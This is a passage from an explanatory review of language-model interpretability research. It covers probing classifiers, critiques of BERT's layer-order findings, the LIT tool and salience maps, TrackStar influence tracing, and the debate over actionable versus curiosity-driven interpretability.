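They then compared the classes with human labels, using a version of F1 that runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when a class contains all of one kind of thing and nothing else. ELMo scored 0.81 on "person", although nobody had given the probe that category. BERT-large scored lower than ELMo on "person", at 0.48, but higher on dates, at 0.70 compared with 0.38. Both encoders also separated small numbers from large ones at about seven, a distinction that isn't in the human labels.

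A probe that separates people from other named things without being taught to do so provides stronger evidence than an ordinary probe. A probe trained to find people will use any clue that helps, but an untaught probe can arrive at the same category only if the difference is prominent in ELMo's vectors.

A failure means much less than a success, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, because the method can miss structure that exists. Both encoders scored 0.03 or lower on events, laws and languages, but this doesn't show that they lack those categories. Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT may have done badly on people because it splits rare names into pieces. On semantic roles, both encoders scored 0.24, slightly below the lexical baseline's 0.26, apparently because they divided the roles more finely than the human labels do, which this score penalises. The method also doesn't test whether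 the model uses a category.

### Does the layer order show a sequence of processing?

Critics have weakened Tenney's claim about layer order more than any other part of his work. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the findings with BERT-base but disputed what they mean. They suspected that a task's expected layer depends partly on context length, the distance from the first to the last word that the label concerns. For example, coreference links phrases that may be far apart, whereas a name is usually a few words long.

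They found that the expected layer rose with context length for coreference, semantic roles, grammatical relations and relation classification. A difference in context length can therefore reverse the apparent order of two tasks. In every range of lengths they tested, grammatical relations had a lower expected layer than names. But if all grammatical relations in a dataset spanned nine words or more and all names spanned three to five, names would appear to come first. By varying the mix of lengths separately for each task, they could put the seven tasks in 196 different orders.

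Seven tasks can be arranged in 5,040 orders, so the data rule out most of them, and some of the 196 that remain require very lopsided datasets. In the example of names and grammatical relations, controlling for length even gives the order of the old pipeline, with parsing first. Still, when Slobodkin and colleagues gave pairs of tasks the same mix of lengths, one gap shrank by 86% and some pairs reversed order. An average over one dataset therefore can't show that a task comes late because it concerns meaning, since the reason may be that its examples are long.

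Niu and colleagues objected to the statistics in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. Using the published scores for BERT-large, they found that one of the paper's two measures, the expected layer, correlates strongly with the pipeline order (0.933), but the other, the centre of gravity, correlates only weakly (0.319, which could easily be chance). They also found that the gain from adding a layer peaks within the first four of the 24 layers for all eight tasks, and at the first layer for six of them.

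Niu and colleagues explain the differences in expected layer by how widely each task's gains are spread. If a task gained equally at all 24 layers, its expected layer would be 12.5, higher than that of a task with most of its gains near the bottom, even though its gains at layers 12 and 13 would be no larger than at any other layer. The tasks late in the pipeline order do have more evenly spread gains. The data therefore fit equally well with syntax and meaning developing side by side, with meaning less concentrated in particular layers. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) noted in *A Primer in BERTology* that Tenney and colleagues had already suggested part of this, namely that syntax can be localised while meaning is spread across the whole model.

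This is a serious objection to the word "pipeline". Niu and colleagues also argue that nobody should average layer numbers because they are only ranks. That argument is less persuasive, since their own correlations treat the pipeline order as numbers too. They also built a new probe that can weight layers differently for each sentence. It separated surface properties, such as sentence length, from the rest, but it could barely distinguish syntactic tasks from semantic ones by layer. However, they tested it on a different set of tasks, and some of the ones classed as semantic, such as whether the subject is singular, are arguably grammatical.

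Tests on other models support a loose version of the order. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, though the order was less clear on a closer look at parts of speech. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025, later retitled *Echoes of BERT*) covers 25 models up to Llama 3.1 and reports that the order broadly holds across eight tasks. It also found that linear probes could recover inflection, such as the past tense in "walked", at every layer. A low expected layer therefore means that information becomes recoverable early, and it may well remain available to all the layers above.

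Attempts to draw exact boundaries between bands of layers have been less successful. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) used probes for seven properties to look for two such boundaries. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the 95% confidence interval for the lower boundary ran from layer 2 to layer 24. Several other models had intervals at least as wide.

None of these studies changed one kind of information to see whether another depended on it. Tenney and colleagues' claim about when labels become recoverable holds fairly well on average. The stronger claim, that BERT carries out the steps of the traditional NLP pipeline, remains unproven.

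### Does decodability predict behaviour?

Elazar, Ravfogel, Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a property by removing information about it from BERT's vectors. They trained a linear probe to find the property, then deleted the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered vectors. If the predictions get worse, BERT was relying on something that the procedure removed.

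Removing part-of-speech information made BERT's predictions much worse. Removing information about where phrases begin and end made almost no difference, although probes could recover it well from the original vectors. Across the properties tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much BERT needed the information. This directly supports Tenney's warning that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information.

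Deleting the directions that carry a word's part of speech may also remove other information, so worse predictions might reflect that loss instead. One of the paper's controls deleted the same number of random directions. This shows whether the damage is greater than a random deletion of that size would cause, but not whether the deleted directions carried only part-of-speech information. If predictions don't get worse, the result is also hard to interpret, because the procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, and BERT's later layers are not linear. Agarwal and colleagues cite similar work by Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in which erasing what a probe had found could change a model's behaviour in predictable ways, but not consistently across models or probes.

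Agarwal and his co-authors tested whether models whose syntax is easier to decode also perform better on grammar. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on each of 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each probe predicts a sentence's grammatical tree, and its score is the share of links it gets right. They measured the models' grammatical performance with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one acceptable and one not. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

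The probe scores explained almost none of the differences in BLiMP scores between models. For the best-known of the three probes, a score 10 points higher predicted a BLiMP score only 1.3 points higher, an effect that could not be distinguished from zero (p = 0.117). The fit explained about 5% of the variation after adjusting for the number of variables. For another probe, the relationship was flat.

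Only one of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP showed a significant relationship, and only for two of the probes. It was anaphor agreement, which covers cases like "themselves" and "herself". The authors doubt even this result, because a control probe trained to recover similarities between word meanings predicted performance on irregular word forms, which have no obvious connection to those similarities.

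They also looked at individual sentences in four difficult sets of pairs, checking whether the probe found the one link that seemed to matter, such as the link between a subject and its verb. In three of the four sets, the probe's success matched the model's only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, about as often as a coin toss would.

These results count against using probe scores to rank models by grammatical ability. They are weaker evidence about whether any particular model uses the syntax that a probe finds. All 32 models might use it and differ in BLiMP scores for other reasons, and Agarwal and colleagues ran no interventions that could show whether they do. They also did not test edge probing, since their probes are designed to find whole trees, while edge probes label spans that the researcher supplies. Their findings therefore support Tenney's caution without contradicting the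 2019 result that encoders contain syntactic information.

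## Interactive tools, training data and other tests beyond the probe

A year after Tenney, Das and Pavlick recommended combining probes with behavioural studies, Tenney helped to build a tool for studying model behaviour. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) introduced LIT, an open-source program that runs in a web browser. A user loads a model and a dataset, edits individual sentences, and immediately sees how the model's output changes.

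They argue that LIT is needed because there is no "silver bullet" for analysing a model. A score over a whole dataset doesn't explain individual predictions, and an explanation of one prediction may not apply to others. Practitioners therefore need several methods, but in 2020 some tools computed only aggregate metrics, others explained only single examples, and switching between them could take days. With LIT, a user can form a hypothesis from one sentence, test it by editing the sentence, and check it against the rest of the data.

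### A film review and two edits

In the paper's first example, Tenney and colleagues tested how well a BERT model handles negation when it classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They searched a standard set of labelled sentences for the word "not" and found 56, all of which BERT classified correctly.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because if most sentences containing "not" are negative, a model could do well by treating "not" as a sign of negative sentiment. The sample is also small enough that a model that gets 5% of such sentences wrong would still get 56 in a row right about one time in 18.

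Tenney and his colleagues next looked at one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." A salience map, which colours each word by how much it appears to matter to the prediction, highlighted "not" and "ultimate". To test the effect of these words, they made two counterfactual versions of the sentence. The prediction was strongly positive when they removed "not", and mildly positive when they kept "not" but replaced "ultimate" with "worst".

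The first edit shows that the prediction depended on "not". The second is more informative, because a model that only counted negative words would find two in "not the worst" and predict a negative review. BERT seems to have combined the two words, much as a human reader would.

Unlike a probe, edits like these can show that a word affects BERT's output. The two inputs differ only in that word, so it must be responsible for any change. But the edits don't show where BERT represents the negation or which layers combine it with the next words.

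### What an overall score hides

In another case study, Tenney and colleagues tested a model that works out who a pronoun refers to. They used Winogender, a set of sentences that each contain a pronoun and two people it could refer to, one named by occupation ("the technician") and the other by role ("the customer"). They selected sentences in which the pronoun refers to the worker and the occupation is one where fewer than 25% of US workers are women. On these sentences, the model was right 83% of the time for male pronouns and 37.5% for female ones.

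If the two kinds of pronoun were equally common, the combined score would be about 60%. From that figure alone, a reader could tell that the model was mediocre but not that its errors fall mostly on sentences about women. Winogender's sentences come in versions that differ only in the pronoun, so the gap between the two scores also shows that the pronoun's gender affects the model's answers.

This is better evidence than the film review, where Tenney and colleagues chose the single sentence and both edits to it. The film review example shows that BERT handled negation in that case, but not how often it does so. To test more sentences, a LIT user can make the same word replacement throughout a dataset, save a group of sentences as a "slice", and compute the model's scores on it, according to PAIR's *UI Guide*. Tenney and colleagues did not report doing this for the film reviews.

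Even with slices, hand-picked examples can mislead. Someone looking for odd predictions will usually find one, and a slice chosen because it looks bad will tend to exaggerate the problem. Users can guard against this by settling on a hypothesis and then testing it on sentences nobody has looked at yet, but LIT leaves that to them.

The tool had other limits in 2020. It could handle only about 10,000 examples at once, so the 30,000 sentence pairs in McCoy and colleagues' word-overlap test were too many. It was not useful for monitoring a model during training. Because it worked with models from any software framework, techniques that manipulate a model's internals needed extra code.

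### LIT and probing classifiers

Tenney and colleagues contrasted LIT with aggregate metrics in general, not with probes, and did not present it as a remedy for the limits of probing. Its documentation doesn't either. The home page, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool*, uses "model probing" to mean salience maps, metrics, edited inputs and similar features. The tutorial index, PAIR's *Model probing for understandable, reliable, and fair NLP*, uses "probing" in a similarly broad sense.

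One of the listed features, TCAV, comes close to a probe. It trains a linear classifier to find the direction in a model's vectors that corresponds to a concept the user chooses. It then measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that direction, which an ordinary probe does not do.

The most direct link between the two lines of work is in the abstract of a talk at Stanford. Tenney planned to present findings on what encoders capture and what happens to that knowledge during fine-tuning, and then efforts "to put this understanding into practice" through LIT. The abstract does not mention any shortcoming of probes that LIT would make up for.

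### How far to trust a salience map

LIT offers several ways of computing salience. Two simple ones, which PAIR's *Components and Features* describes, start from the gradient, meaning how much the model's score for a prediction, $\hat{y}$, would change if someone slightly adjusted each number in a word's vector, $x_i$. One method takes the length of the gradient, and the other multiplies the gradient by the vector itself:

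$$\text{length}_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \hat{y} \rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \text{product}_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} \hat{y}$$

Suppose a word has the vector (1, 2) and the gradient (0.3, −0.4). The gradient's length is 0.5, so the first method marks the word as fairly important. The dot product of the two is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the second method marks the word as counting against the prediction.

Both methods measure the effect of tiny adjustments, whereas replacing a word is a large change. A gradient can also fall to zero for a word that matters, if the model already gives its answer such a high probability that a small adjustment makes no difference. PAIR's tutorial *Salience Maps for Text* warns that there is no simple way to distinguish such a word from an irrelevant one, and that people tend to trust salience scores too much. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*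 (2021), used LIT to show that different methods can highlight quite different words in the same text.

The tutorial's example shows why a map needs a follow-up test. A small classifier had labelled a review of an actress's performance as negative, and two of the three methods gave "actress" and "her" significant weight in favour of that label, a possible sign of sexism. When the user changed the words to "actor" and "his", the prediction stayed negative and the model's confidence barely moved. The map could show that a word mattered but not which of its properties was responsible, and here it apparently wasn't gender. PAIR limits the conclusion to "this particular example", and one edited sentence can't support a broader claim.

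In *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) extended these maps to long prompts for large language models. Their tool adds up the scores of small pieces of text to show which sentence or paragraph of a prompt appears to matter most.

In their main example, a developer has written a prompt for recommending dishes, and the model suggests the quiche to someone who can't eat eggs. The map highlights part of a sample answer in the prompt, about onion soup for someone who dislikes onions. It doesn't identify what is wrong, but when the developer looks there, they notice that the sample goes on to recommend the soup, probably because of a copying mistake.

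In a second, less encouraging example, a model got a maths problem wrong, and its salience was spread evenly over the earlier answers. After the developer removed some calculation notes from the prompt, salience concentrated on the numbers that mattered, as the developer had hoped, but the model still got the answer wrong.

Tenney and his co-authors say that most salience methods "do not causally predict model behavior" but are useful as heuristics. They cite mixed evidence on whether salience maps reflect what a model relies on, including a finding by Bastings and colleagues that this depends on the model's architecture and the task. They also cite a study Tenney co-wrote on how machine learning practitioners take up interpretability tools, *From Discovery to Adoption* (Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues, 2023). They report that participants could make sense of salience results when they had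 a concrete task to do, which is evidence that the maps are usable, not that they are right. Orgad and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that people outside the field often lack the expertise these methods require, and add that such people rarely adopt them.

### Do the texts that state a fact influence the answer?

Salience maps trace a prediction to words in the input, but some errors come from the training data. In one example from the 2020 LIT paper, a summarisation model wrote that the cricketer Alastair Cook "was replaces as captain by former captain". Tenney and his colleagues retrieved the 25 training examples whose vectors were most similar. "Captain" appeared in them 34 times and "former" 16 times, which suggested that the model had learned the phrase from such stories. However, a training example can be similar without having influenced the model.

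*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), with Tenney as last author, distinguishes the texts that state a fact from the texts that most affect a model's answer about it. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million passages from the web, and gave it prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". They then looked for both kinds of text for 5,415 facts.

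Their method, TrackStar, uses gradients again, but this time with respect to the model's weights. For any text, the gradient describes how training on it would push each weight. TrackStar corrects the gradients for a few sources of noise, scales each to length 1, and multiplies the one for a training text $z_m$ by the one for the prompt and its answer $z_q$:

$$I(z_m, z_q) = \bar{G}(z_m) \cdot \bar{G}(z_q)$$

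A high score means that the passage and the prompt with its answer push the weights in the same direction, so training on the passage should make the answer more likely. For example, if a model had only two weights and the prompt and answer had the gradient (0.6, 0.8), a passage with the gradient (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96. A passage with the gradient (0.8, −0.6) would score 0, because the effects of its two weight changes on the answer would cancel out.

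To check influence directly, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved text and measured the change in the probability of the right answer, averaged over the top 10 texts for each fact. To check whether a method finds texts that state the fact, they used the mean reciprocal rank. It averages a score for each fact, which is 1 if the first text in the list states the fact, 1/2 if the second is the first to do so, and so on.

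They compared TrackStar with BM25, a classic keyword search, and Gecko, which finds texts with similar meanings. They searched both 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, annotated with the facts they contain, and all of C4. The gains are in percentage points.

| Selection method | Wikipedia: rank score | Wikipedia: gain in probability | C4: rank score | C4: gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
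| Annotated sentences stating the fact | | 0.52 | | |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31 | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 | 0.338 | 2.11 |

The texts that state a fact are often not the ones that most influence a model's answer. Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer more than twice as much. On Wikipedia, they raised it more than sentences known to state the fact.

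Many of the other influential passages contained partial clues. For a prompt about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. The shared first name may have helped the model correctly guess Addis Ababa. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage gave Amsterdam as the poet's birthplace. Others were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement that was the top passage for a prompt about the city where Cadillac was formed.

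The size of the gap should be treated with some caution because the influence test favours TrackStar. One more training step changes the answer's probability roughly in line with the match between the two gradients, and TrackStar ranks texts by a version of that match. The test also measures what a text would add to a finished model, so repeating a passage that taught the model a fact early in training may have little effect. The direct test would be to remove the passage and retrain from scratch, which would take far too much computation at this scale.

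The gap may also shrink as models improve. Chang and colleagues trained versions with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and found that for larger models and later in training, the influential texts were more likely to state the fact. The largest version completed only 32.4% of the full set of factual prompts correctly, so a more accurate model might depend less on guesses from names and places.

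### Judging interpretability by what it makes possible

The 2026 position paper by Orgad and colleagues proposes standards for interpretability research as a whole. It draws on a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability that Tenney helped to organise at ICML, a machine learning conference. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to the workshop, at least one reviewer complained that the work was not actionable enough. In a companion post, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), the same authors name probing among the thriving areas of a field that has mostly not led to practical improvements.

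Three of the paper's tests bear directly on probes. One, which the paper calls mechanistic faithfulness, requires an intervention, so a probe's score alone can't satisfy it. For example, if researchers think they have found the component that compares two items when a model sorts a list, they should be able to change that component and make the model swap the two items.

A component is specific if it is tied to only one behaviour. If a neuron specifically controls the sentiment of a review, changing it should alter the tone without affecting the facts in the review or the model's performance on other tasks. Specificity needs its own test because an intervention such as amnesic probing may remove more than the intended property.

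Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with simpler ones, such as rewriting the prompt or fine-tuning the model. They complain that the field is "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with each other. In support, they cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

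By these standards, the 2019 edge probing paper would count as exploratory work. It compared encoders carefully but recommended no particular change to them. Orgad and colleagues call such work "imperative to drive the field forward", and say they don't expect every study to be useful immediately.

Some months before the position paper appeared, David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, argued against judging research too narrowly by its uses. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to the researcher Neel Nanda's call for "pragmatic interpretability". Bau's example is Venetian glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were making spectacles, which were plainly useful. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope, and the Venetian senators doubled his salary because they could use it to spot distant ships. Then he pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason,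 and found the moons of Jupiter.

Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity. It is a second example of intelligence that researchers can take apart, so they can now study by experiment what thinking or belief is. When a reader objected that Galileo was trying to settle the great debate of his time rather than acting out of idle curiosity, Bau agreed and revised the post. He therefore argues for pursuing important questions that have no obvious use, not for studying whatever comes to mind.

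Orgad and colleagues reply that they do not disagree. They take Bau's point to be that nobody can yet tell which techniques will turn out to be useful, and answer that the field will have more impact if it keeps track of what its findings make possible. This answers only part of the objection, because Bau also says that researchers should pursue these questions "even if there is no practical reason" to do so. On that view, a discovery about how models represent meaning would be a success even if nobody ever used it.

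The disagreement affects some of the tests more than others. Comparison with prompting measures usefulness, so someone who only wants to know how a model works could reasonably skip it. Faithfulness and specificity test whether an explanation is true, so curiosity-driven research needs them just as much. Both sides cite a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues, who located facts inside a GPT model and edited them. Bau lists it as research into fundamental questions, while Orgad and colleagues cite it as a precise action with demonstrated results.
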